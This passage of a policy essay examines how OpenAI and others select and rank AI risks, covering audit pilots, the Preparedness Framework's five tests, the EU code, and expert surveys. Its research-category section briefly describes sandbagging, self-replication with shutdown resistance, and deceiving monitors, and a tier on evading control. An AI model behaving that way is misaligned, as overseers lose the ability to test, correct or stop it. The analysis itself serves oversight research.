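These claims are important, and Apollo might find that some are false. But confirming all four would not show whether subversion deserved attention ahead of, say, help with biological weapons. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

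METR has more freedom to set its own priorities. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI and METR agree on the run and the access beforehand, so METR can choose where to look only within that run.

Transluce comes closest to auditing a method. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes its six-week review of the scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. A review of scope can find gaps in OpenAI's tests, much as GAO found that the DHS template left out likelihood. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will publish which requests for access OpenAI turned down. However, OpenAI approves the staff and can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models used only internally.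 The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

None of the four pilots is due to examine how OpenAI chooses which dangers to track or how it ranks them. The company has limited the first phase to alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, which is itself a decision about which risks to examine first. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. The pilots mostly concern unintended behaviour, which may be the right place to start, since four small teams can't check everything.

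Brundage and colleagues would include a company's safety decision-making in the audit and have auditors set their own criteria instead of just checking the company against its preferred ones. They also propose four levels of assurance, which rise as the auditor has to take less on trust. Current practice reaches the lowest level at best, and the top two aren't yet feasible. An audit of a company's priorities probably wouldn't need the most advanced techniques, but it would need the list of dangers the company considered, the reasons for dropping some of them, and evidence that staff applied the same rule to every danger.

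Much of that evidence may never have reached a formal document, which makes access to staff important. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Critics told NPR that the programme falls far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Apollo still can't publish what it learns in those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.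 If an employee told Apollo why the company had stopped testing for some danger, Apollo might have to leave that out of its report.

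## How OpenAI chooses which dangers to track, and what the EU code requires

OpenAI's outside assessors will not examine how the company chooses which dangers to track, but OpenAI has at least published its tests for choosing them. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a policy that dates from December 2023. Under it, the company measures certain abilities of an AI model before a major release and can hold the model back if they are too strong. OpenAI groups these abilities into three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI research, including research on itself).

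### Five tests

OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates passes all of these tests:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** there is a plausible scenario in which the harm is severe.
- **Net new:** nobody could have brought about the outcome with the tools of about 2021, at that scale, with that kind of attacker or at that cost.
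- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it chose this high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

This screening rule excludes even extremely severe dangers if they are hard to measure. OpenAI does not rank the three categories that pass, but within one of them it prioritizes biological evaluations over chemical ones on severity alone, because biological weapons could do more damage.

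Each tracked category has two thresholds. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before release. It reaches Critical when it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI then needs safeguards during development as well. In biology, a High model gives meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known threat, while a Critical model could help an expert create a dangerous new threat.

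### Who decides

A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the scenarios for each category and any proposed change to the framework. It makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee decides. The same leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can decide without the group's participation. A safety committee of the board can review decisions and demand reports, and the board itself can reverse them. OpenAI consults outside experts when it thinks this is appropriate, but they have no vote.

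Readers therefore know who is responsible for the list, which many organisations don't disclose. They know less about how OpenAI applies the tests. OpenAI describes a "holistic risk assessment" after which it "may decide" to monitor a capability, but it doesn't publish the candidates it considered, the evidence on each, or which test a rejected candidate failed. Without that information, an outsider can't reproduce the result, even though the rule is explicit.

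It is unclear who does the groundwork at present. According to Constantin (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Biological weapons and mass persuasion

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale, when it introduced the five tests in April 2025. The table shows how persuasion and biological weapons fare on each test. The verdicts are inferred from OpenAI's definitions, because the company has published only its overall conclusions.

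| Test | Help with biological weapons | Mass persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Pass. A model coaches a novice through work that used to need an expert. | Probably a pass. A model runs a campaign that incites violence or swings an election. |
| Measurable | Pass, using stand-in tasks. | Partly. Researchers can measure changes of opinion, but not easily the harm that follows. |
| Severe | Pass. A new pathogen could kill millions. | Depends on the scenario. A stolen election may kill nobody. |
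| Net new | Pass, because the attacker no longer needs the same expertise. | Arguable. Propaganda is old, but cheap personal persuasion of millions of people is not. |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Pass. An outbreak may be impossible to contain. | Probably a fail for slow changes in opinion, less clearly for a single election. |

Biological weapons easily meet the criteria for tracking, but measuring the danger still takes a lot of judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September, describes a test in which the model predicts how mutations affect a harmless human protein. OpenAI uses this as a stand-in for some of the skills a weapon designer would need. Astra scored 0.40, below the threshold of 0.60. OpenAI set that threshold after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admits that it was difficult to set.

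Another test consists of 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge, with a threshold of 80% set by experts. Astra scored 63% if refusals count as wrong and 90% if they count as right, so whether it reaches the threshold depends on how the company counts them. These tests are reasonable ways to study something that nobody should test directly. They also show how indirect the measurements can be for a category of danger that OpenAI considers measurable.

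OpenAI had been testing models for persuasion before release, so it probably didn't rule out persuasion for being unmeasurable. Researchers can measure it too. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, mention research by Cornell and MIT which found that conversations with chatbots effectively got people to question conspiracy theories. But such results are hard to interpret, because the ability to talk someone out of a false belief is presumably much the same as the ability to talk them into one.

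OpenAI's stated reason is that persuasion risks do not fit its criteria, particularly its definition of severe harm. It also argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. The accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), says OpenAI will instead handle persuasion through the document that sets out how its models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations.

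Several critics objected to the decision. Courtney Radsch, a researcher at Brookings and other institutes, told Goldman and Kahn that it ignored context, because persuasion may be far more dangerous for children, for people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake given how persuasive the models were becoming. He also wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue, but offered no evidence. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies downgraded risks just as their systems were getting close to posing them.

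In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepted that society has to deal with much ordinary persuasion. But he argued that no response by society could cope with a model that reached the Critical threshold in OpenAI's 2023 framework, meaning one so persuasive that it could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. He also argued that a preparedness framework is meant to watch for dangers long before they arrive.

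He seems right, at least for the extreme scenario, because a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything could quickly cause thousands of deaths. OpenAI's reply fits a much milder scenario of political advertising and fake accounts. Whether the category meets OpenAI's criteria depends on which scenario the company has in mind, just as a hazard's place on the British risk matrix depends on which worst case the department chooses. The British government publishes most of its scenarios, but OpenAI published them only for the categories it kept.

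An AI safety researcher at another organisation defended OpenAI, telling Goldman and Kahn anonymously that it was reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through the terms of service. The researcher said that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and is a vaguer and more ambivalent danger than a chemical attack. This is a good argument against a strict numerical threshold for persuasion, but a weaker one against keeping the subject on a list of things to study.

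### What the tests value

None of the five tests is purely technical. Each one favours some dangers over others, and reasonable people could set it differently.

The plausibility test is lenient because a danger passes if someone can identify a path to harm, whether its chance is one in ten or one in a million. This keeps unlikely catastrophes under consideration, but likelihood, one of the two factors in expected harm, has no further role in the five tests. The test does exclude dangers that nobody can yet explain, so the burden of proof falls on whoever raises the alarm.

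The severity test excludes any harm below its threshold, however likely that harm is. Suppose one AI-enabled danger has a 10% chance each year of killing 900 people, and another has a 0.1% chance of killing 5,000. The expected tolls are 90 deaths a year and 5, but only the second danger can qualify as severe. The definition also counts only deaths, grave injuries and financial losses, so loss of privacy or the corruption of an election counts only if it leads to one of those. This is a choice about what matters, or at least about what justifies delaying a release, though a company might defend it on the ground that these harms are easier to agree on than damage to democracy.

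Requiring harms to be new directs effort to what AI adds. The fixed baseline of 2021 matters because if OpenAI compared each model with whatever was already available, every release would make the next one look harmless, since the danger would no longer be new. However, the framework does allow OpenAI to respond to what rivals release. If a rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards, OpenAI may relax its requirements, provided that it says so publicly, judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully and remains more protective than the rival. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, responded to the update by telling Fortune that the "race to the bottom" was speeding up.

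The measurability test can remove a danger from the list for reasons unrelated to its severity. The clearest example is from 2025, when OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks out of the tracked list. It explained that the necessary knowledge is classified, that fissile material is hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. Of these reasons, only the difficulty of getting fissile material suggests that the risk is small, because secrecy just limits what OpenAI can find out.

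There is still a practical case for tracking only dangers that can be measured. A threshold is useless unless someone can tell when a model has crossed it, and no one can audit a promise to stop at a point that can't be measured. If OpenAI tracked ten dangers and could measure only three, its staff might produce seven sets of meaningless scores. But a company can usually measure more if it spends more. If it invests mainly in the dangers it already tracks, the others stay hard to measure and so stay off the list.

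The last test, on sudden or irreversible harm, excludes only harms that are both gradual and fixable, such as a slow rise in emotional dependence on chatbots that a later change to the product could reverse. A danger that builds up over ten years still passes if nothing feasible can stop it. The distinction is sensible because a company can release a model, watch for slow, reversible harms and correct them, but it can act on sudden or permanent harms only before release.

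But a fixable harm may go unfixed because the damage is spread thinly over millions of people, the cause is disputed, or the remedy would cost the company money. By the time the evidence is good enough to force a change, people may have come to rely on the product. The British government also separates chronic risks from sudden ones, but it publishes an analysis of the chronic ones, whereas OpenAI's framework has no equivalent for slow harms.

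### Where the other dangers go

OpenAI's reply is that failing the tests doesn't mean being ignored. It has a second list, the Research Categories, for capabilities that could cause or contribute to severe harm but don't yet qualify for tracking. There are five:

- carrying out long tasks without human direction
- sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse in a test than it could
- autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself, acquires resources and resists shutdown
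- undermining safeguards, for instance by deceiving the people or systems that monitor it
- nuclear and radiological weapons

For these dangers, OpenAI promises to develop its scenarios, work on better measurements and share summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can recommend changes. A danger can move onto the tracked list this way, and OpenAI names autonomous replication as one it could move.

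Some of these categories also have immediate effects. If a model has reached High in any tracked category and can pursue long tasks by itself, OpenAI requires a report on the safeguards meant to keep the model from acting against its developers' intentions. For sandbagging, the company will either find a way to get the model's best performance or assume a conservative upper limit for it. This is a useful precedent because it shows OpenAI can write a rule for something it can't measure properly.

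Unlike a tracked category, a Research Category has no High or Critical threshold, so no result in it can stop a release by itself. Most of the loss-of-control dangers that now worry UK ministers are in Research Categories.

Persuasion is on neither list. Taken literally, this means OpenAI judged in 2025 that persuasion had no potential to contribute to severe harm, although the company may have preferred to deal with it elsewhere. OpenAI instead relies on policies that mostly work after release. Investigators can find an influence operation that uses thousands of accounts, close the accounts and publish their findings. They are less likely to notice a model that subtly changes its ordinary users' opinions, because no account is breaking a rule.

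### What the EU code requires

The European Union gave companies less freedom to leave manipulation out. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that such models could cause across the EU. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that companies can sign to show how they comply.

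A company that signs the code must first list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and then decide which are systemic. The code requires it to consider, among other things, how quickly a harm would arise, whether it would set off further harms and how hard it would be to reverse.

OpenAI's criteria partly overlap with the code's, but OpenAI doesn't track harms that are both slow and reversible. Under the code, speed and irreversibility make a risk more likely to count as systemic, but a risk can qualify without them.

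Whatever this search turns up, the company must also assess four risks that the code names:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- large-scale cyberattacks
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference

In April 2025, the week OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament were worried about the latest draft of the code. Testing for disinformation and threats to democracy had been mandatory, but the new draft only asked companies to consider it. The final code made harmful manipulation one of the four compulsory subjects.

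For each systemic risk, the company works out scenarios in which the harm could happen and decides in advance how much risk it will accept. It usually does this by defining tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, including at least one the model has not yet reached. It then compares the model with the tiers, allows a safety margin for measurement errors, and releases the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. The EU has chosen the risks, but the code leaves the company to decide where to set the tiers.

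### One company, two lists

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as the safety framework that California's law requires and as the public summary of the framework that the EU code requires. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so the company works with two lists of risks at once.

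| Danger | OpenAI's own framework | Framework for regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Systemic risk, three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research | Systemic risk, still under research |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Systemic risk, three tiers |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked | Part of loss of control |
| Models that evade human control | Research | Systemic risk, three tiers, mostly exploratory |
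| Manipulation | On neither list | Systemic risk, no published tiers |

For biological weapons and cyberattacks, Tiers 2 and 3 in the newer regulations have almost the same wording as High and Critical in the older ones.

The change is larger for loss of control, which OpenAI's own framework treats mostly as a matter for research and the regulatory version divides into three levels. At tier 2, a model can handle long projects about as well as a human expert and reliably avoid detection across a variety of tests. At tier 3, it is better than the best experts, and monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out an attempt to escape human control. OpenAI warns that these tiers may change substantially. Still, it has now defined levels for a danger it previously considered too immature for its tracked list, which suggests that it hadn't done so earlier partly because it was under too little pressure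 to try.

OpenAI's handling of manipulation has changed least in practice. OpenAI lists it as a systemic risk but gives no tiers for it. It estimates severity and probability for the other three risks, but says it is "still in the early stages" of finding a way to assess manipulation. It thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand, which is the policy it adopted in April 2025 when it removed persuasion from its own list.

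The EU added manipulation to OpenAI's list of priorities, but this has not visibly changed how OpenAI treats it so far. That fits poorly with a code built on measurable tiers, although the published document is a summary and regulators may have seen more. The listing's one real effect is that OpenAI's leaders can't drop manipulation from the EU's list while the company follows the code, whereas they could choose to drop persuasion from their own framework.

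The two documents also set very different thresholds for severe harm. The version for regulators includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. These figures are close to those in California's law. OpenAI's own framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is at least 20 times as high for deaths and at least 100 times as high for damage.

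These pairs of figures imply exchange rates between lives and money, as the bands in the British register do. If 50 deaths are as serious as $1 billion in damage, each death is equivalent to $20 million. If 2,000 deaths are as serious as $200 billion, each is equivalent to $100 million. Presumably neither California nor OpenAI meant to put a price on a life. Under OpenAI's own figures, a cyberattack that killed 2,000 people and cost very little would reach the threshold, but one that cost $80 billion and killed nobody would not. Both would exceed the thresholds in the framework for regulators many times over.

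Neither pair of figures is a good measure of harm from manipulation. A campaign that swung a national election might cause no deaths and no insurable losses. OpenAI's regulatory definition only "includes" the 50 deaths and $1 billion, so other severe harms can count. But the company doesn't say how severe a harm to democracy would have to be to count.

The framework for regulators is no easier to reproduce than the older one. To decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI considers the tiers, the scale and probability of harm, its safeguards and a safety margin, and then makes a holistic judgement. It records a justification, including foreseeable conditions that would invalidate it. This is good practice, and an auditor who could read those records would learn a lot about the company's priorities, but the public sees only the description of the procedure.

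### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which already covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI research. The company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets each threshold at the minimum capability needed to cause harm in that way. Readers can see how DeepMind sets thresholds for the dangers it chose, but the method doesn't include tests that every candidate danger must pass, so a critic can't tell why some other danger is missing.

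Anthropic had a shorter list in the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since rewritten. It set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for AI research, and included cyberattacks among the capabilities it wanted to investigate further. It explained the thresholds it chose but gave no general criteria comparable to OpenAI's five. In 2025, three leading companies with access to much the same research therefore disagreed about whether cyberattacks and manipulation needed thresholds. OpenAI's choices are the easiest to criticise partly because it was the most open about its rule for choosing.

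### The first Critical model

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached its framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. Earlier models had reached only High. By 1 September it had enough evidence to be sure, and *Path to Astra* (2026) designated the model Critical. This means that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later OpenAI released the model with a *Safety overview* (2026) that began with the designation.

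Partly because of the Critical finding in a category it tracks, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A security incident in July had already led to some of these measures. OpenAI does not track persuasion, so a finding that Astra was dangerously persuasive would have crossed no threshold and triggered no set response.

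On 7 August, OpenAI also began tightening controls before it had finished measuring, because it could not show that the model was below the threshold. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes this as a general practice. OpenAI therefore treats uncertainty as a reason for caution once it tracks a category of danger. But when it is deciding whether to track a category, uncertainty counts against tracking it, because OpenAI assigns dangers it can't measure to research instead.

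It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its own rules for a Critical model. The 2025 framework required the company to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused the work that did not meet its new security requirements but continued some smaller-scale training and evaluation. In September it said the safeguards must robustly prevent attackers from misusing the model and quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. An auditor would have to decide whether a partial pause counts as a halt and whether these general aims count as a standard.

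OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Stein-Perlman had identified the weakness in that phrase when the framework came out. He wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the new structure was more sensible than the old one, but that the sections on safeguards generally did not say how sure the company had to be, so the document wasn't much of a commitment. The Michael Dukakis Institute, which is promoting a registry of its own, similarly objects that OpenAI wrote the threshold and the scale behind the designation and also carried out the assessment. Nobody outside can say whether another company's model at that company's highest level is equally dangerous.

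In 2025 OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it would "evolve" the framework and that it needed an approach broader than the framework itself. Constantin (2026) described this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Astra came out before any new version did, and none seems to have appeared since. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still assesses models in the same three tracked categories.

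EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the newest version of Astra reached Critical for cybersecurity and High for AI self-improvement and for biological and chemical weapons. These levels are not comparable across categories, so they don't show that cyberattacks are the greatest danger. Each level describes what a model can do in one field, measured against a scenario for that field. A High rating in biology could represent more expected deaths than a Critical rating in cybersecurity, or fewer, and OpenAI publishes no common scale for comparing them.

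The changes OpenAI has announced concern safeguards during training and deployment. It has also promised to adapt its approach to the capabilities of future models and to involve outside organisations as it does so. It hasn't said whether it will revise the five tests, or whether those organisations will have any say in which dangers it tracks.

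## Two expert surveys that rank AI risks and safety research

OpenAI's leaders decide among themselves which dangers the company tracks. Another approach is to ask many outside experts and publish their answers. Saeri and colleagues, a team led from MIT and the University of Queensland, did this for 24 AI risks in a Delphi study, a survey with several rounds in which experts see each other's anonymous answers and may revise their own. They surveyed the experts between September and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. Earlier in 2025, a think tank had asked a smaller group which kinds of safety research most deserve funding.

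### How the Delphi study worked

The panel had 272 members from 37 countries. Members needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of work on AI risk or governance. About 45% of those who named an employer worked at universities, nine worked at leading AI companies, and twelve worked in government. All three rounds were completed by 214 members.

Members rated only the risks they felt qualified to judge, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for the study's two scenarios, "business as usual" (no new safeguards against AI risks) and "pragmatic mitigations" (practical, cost-effective ones). In later rounds, members saw charts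 of the group's ratings and read each other's comments before deciding whether to change their answers.

Spreading points lets people express doubt. One member, writing about discrimination, put 70 points on substantial harm (level 3) and 30 on severe harm (level 4). That works out as a mean severity of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3. Averaging over all the raters gives the risk's score out of 5, and averaging the points they put on level 5 gives its chance of catastrophe. These risks had the highest scores under business as usual:

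| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval for that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems with abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse or from the system itself. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that pushes developers to release unsafe systems.

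Members gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030, the result that drew most attention. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. Mitigation lowered some estimates much more than others. Competitive dynamics dropped from about 17% to 7%, while environmental harm was still at 12%. But members had only a one-sentence description of the mitigations, so they may have imagined quite different policies.

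Members also considered users and the general public the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks. They gave most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

### Five places within 0.05 points

The order of these five risks is falsely precise because it is reported more finely than the evidence allows. Mean severity falls by 0.05 from first place to fifth. A member who moved 5 of their 100 points up one level would change their own score by that much. People also tend to answer in round numbers, as the member who wrote about discrimination did. Averaging over dozens of raters makes a score steadier, but not nearly enough to separate 3.49 from 3.47.

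The intervals in the table show how far the chance of catastrophe might have moved with a different draw of experts. All five include 17% and 18%. (Saeri and colleagues give the intervals for mean severity only in a chart.)

Even the official summaries differ on which risks rank highest. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the public page about the results, lists dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and weaponization as the most severe. The paper's executive summary leaves out competitive dynamics, which tied for first, and includes false information, which came fifth. The scores are so close that neither choice matters much, but people who read only one summary would get a different idea of what the experts said from people who read only the other.

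Some of the differences are probably real. Two figures can differ even if their intervals overlap, and the experts put the chance of catastrophe nearly nine percentage points higher for dangerous capabilities than for false information. Judging from the widths of the intervals, that gap is probably too big to be an accident of who joined the panel. But the data don't support calling dangerous capabilities the single most severe risk.

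The count of 18 is also uncertain. It includes false information, whose interval starts at 8.9%, below the 10% that Saeri and colleagues describe as a reference level. They warn that small changes to the wording of the severity scale could move risks across that level.

Readers also cannot combine the 18 figures into an overall chance of catastrophe, because the risks are closely related. An AI-assisted biological attack belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so members may have had the same disaster in mind when they rated each. If 18 unrelated risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85%, but the members never estimated a combined chance.

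MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive chart of the results, lets readers sort the risks by chance of catastrophe, mean severity or how much mitigation helps. This is a good way to show that there is more than one ranking. The instructions wrongly describe the default bars as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic". The experts didn't have to choose a level, and 21.5% is the average chance they gave.

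### The weights inside the severity scale

To help members compare unlike harms, Saeri and colleagues described every level of severity in ten ways, one for each kind of harm. These are the top three levels for four of the ten:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | systematic voter suppression | breach affecting up to 1 million people |
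| 4, severe | up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | authoritarian takeover | breach affecting over 1 million people |
| 5, catastrophic | over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion–$10 trillion or more | global democratic collapse or "authoritarian lock-in" | total surveillance state |

All the harms in a row count equally, so the rows imply weights that nobody asked the experts to set. A million deaths count the same as a loss of $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. OpenAI's definition of severe harm implies a figure about a thousand times as high. A million deaths also count the same as authoritarian lock-in, a tyranny that nobody can remove. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that lock-in might be equivalent to closer to 100 million deaths.

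Given these weights, a headline figure such as a 21.5% chance of catastrophe could refer to a million deaths or to a $100 billion loss, depending on which a member had in mind. A loss of that size is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. Saeri and colleagues say that members may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify and imagined different routes to the same level. As on the British risk matrix, the top level has no upper limit, so a million deaths and human extinction get the same score.

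After a trial with six experts, the researchers raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some existing harms cost more than $10 billion a year. Losses between those two amounts now have no severity level. One member thought it would be hard to keep the cost of AI discrimination under $20 billion a year, even with mitigations. A loss of $20 billion in one year falls into the gap, but over the study's five years it adds up to $100 billion and counts as catastrophic.

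Numbering the levels 1 to 5 introduces a second set of weights. The average treats every step as equal, but for financial loss each of the first four levels is roughly a hundred times as large as the one below. A risk that is certain to cost $10 million and a risk with an even chance of costing nothing or $100 billion both have a mean severity of 3, but the second has an expected loss of $50 billion, 5,000 times that of the first.

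Ranking by mean severity therefore favours risks that will reliably do moderate damage over unlikely ones that could do enormous damage. This may explain how false information got into the top five. AI misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that conflict with what people want, scored lower than false information on mean severity, even though its chance of catastrophe was higher (about 17%, compared with 12.8%).

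### Overreliance, and what the scale leaves out

From the full list of 24 risks, all the members also picked up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks were picked most often, by 26.8% of the panel, followed by power centralization, at 23.5%. Overreliance, or trusting or depending on AI too much, ranked eighth by concern but 20th by severity.

Part of the difference may come from members voting on subjects they knew little about. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that people cared about things the severity scale doesn't fully capture. Overreliance fits that explanation well, because the study's definition includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties. None of the ten kinds of harm covers loneliness or psychological damage, so a member who stuck to the scale couldn't record them.

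The researchers left the welfare of AI systems out of the main charts because the scale covered only harms to people and institutions, and they warned readers not to take its low score to mean it was unimportant. Overreliance didn't fit the scale either, and arguably deserves a similar warning.

The concern ranking depends on how the researchers divided up the risks. Disinformation and influence was chosen by 22.1% of the panel, and loss of consensus reality, in which people no longer agree on basic facts, by 21.6%. If these two similar categories had been combined, between 22.1% and 43.7% of the panel would have chosen the result, depending on how many members chose both. The combined category would have ranked above weapons and cyberattacks if fewer than about four-fifths of those who chose loss of consensus reality also chose disinformation.

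### What open data can fix

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some panel members nominated themselves, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. They also note that members were subject specialists without a record of accurate forecasting, and that earlier research found specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. They report that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, which isn't very reassuring, because 2% and 20% are an order of magnitude apart.

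Exaggeration affects a ranking less if everyone exaggerates equally, because the order stays the same. Uneven exaggeration is a bigger problem, and it is possible here because members rated only their own subjects. The 34 people who judged environmental harm were a different group from the 84 who judged weapons and cyberattacks, and one group may have been gloomier.

Because the researchers published the data, outsiders can test this by checking whether the order holds among members who rated both risks. They could also look into a discrepancy over what counts as consensus on who is vulnerable or responsible. In the main paper, more than 60% of answers must equal the median, but in the supplement the threshold is more than 50%. Outsiders can't run checks like these on the British register or OpenAI's framework.

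The study's data are open, but they don't cover how tractable each risk is or which mitigations would work, because the researchers didn't ask. They say they prioritized risks by perceived danger, not by comparing costs and benefits. The study therefore mainly ranks risks by size, despite the word "prioritization" in its title. It also dates from late 2025, before the AI agent incidents of summer 2026 and before OpenAI rated a model Critical.

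### Ranking research instead of risks

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank behind the earlier survey, did ask about tractability. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. They invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025.

Participants rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement on importance was that solving the area's core problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage). The statement on tractability was that an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each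 area's two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25.

| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
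| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Participants generally preferred practical testing and monitoring to theory. Third place went to a category that combined persuasion with three other subjects. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion a month earlier.

The 546 assessments average only about five per area, and the top area's importance score rests on three ratings. If one of those three people had answered "neutral", the area's promise score would have dropped from 21.25 to 18.4, and it would have come sixth. The area that did come sixth, detecting abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured, had 16 raters who largely agreed, so its score of 18.59 is better supported than the top area's. O'Brien and colleagues advise treating the results as directional, which seems right for the general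 preference for testing but too strong for the exact order.

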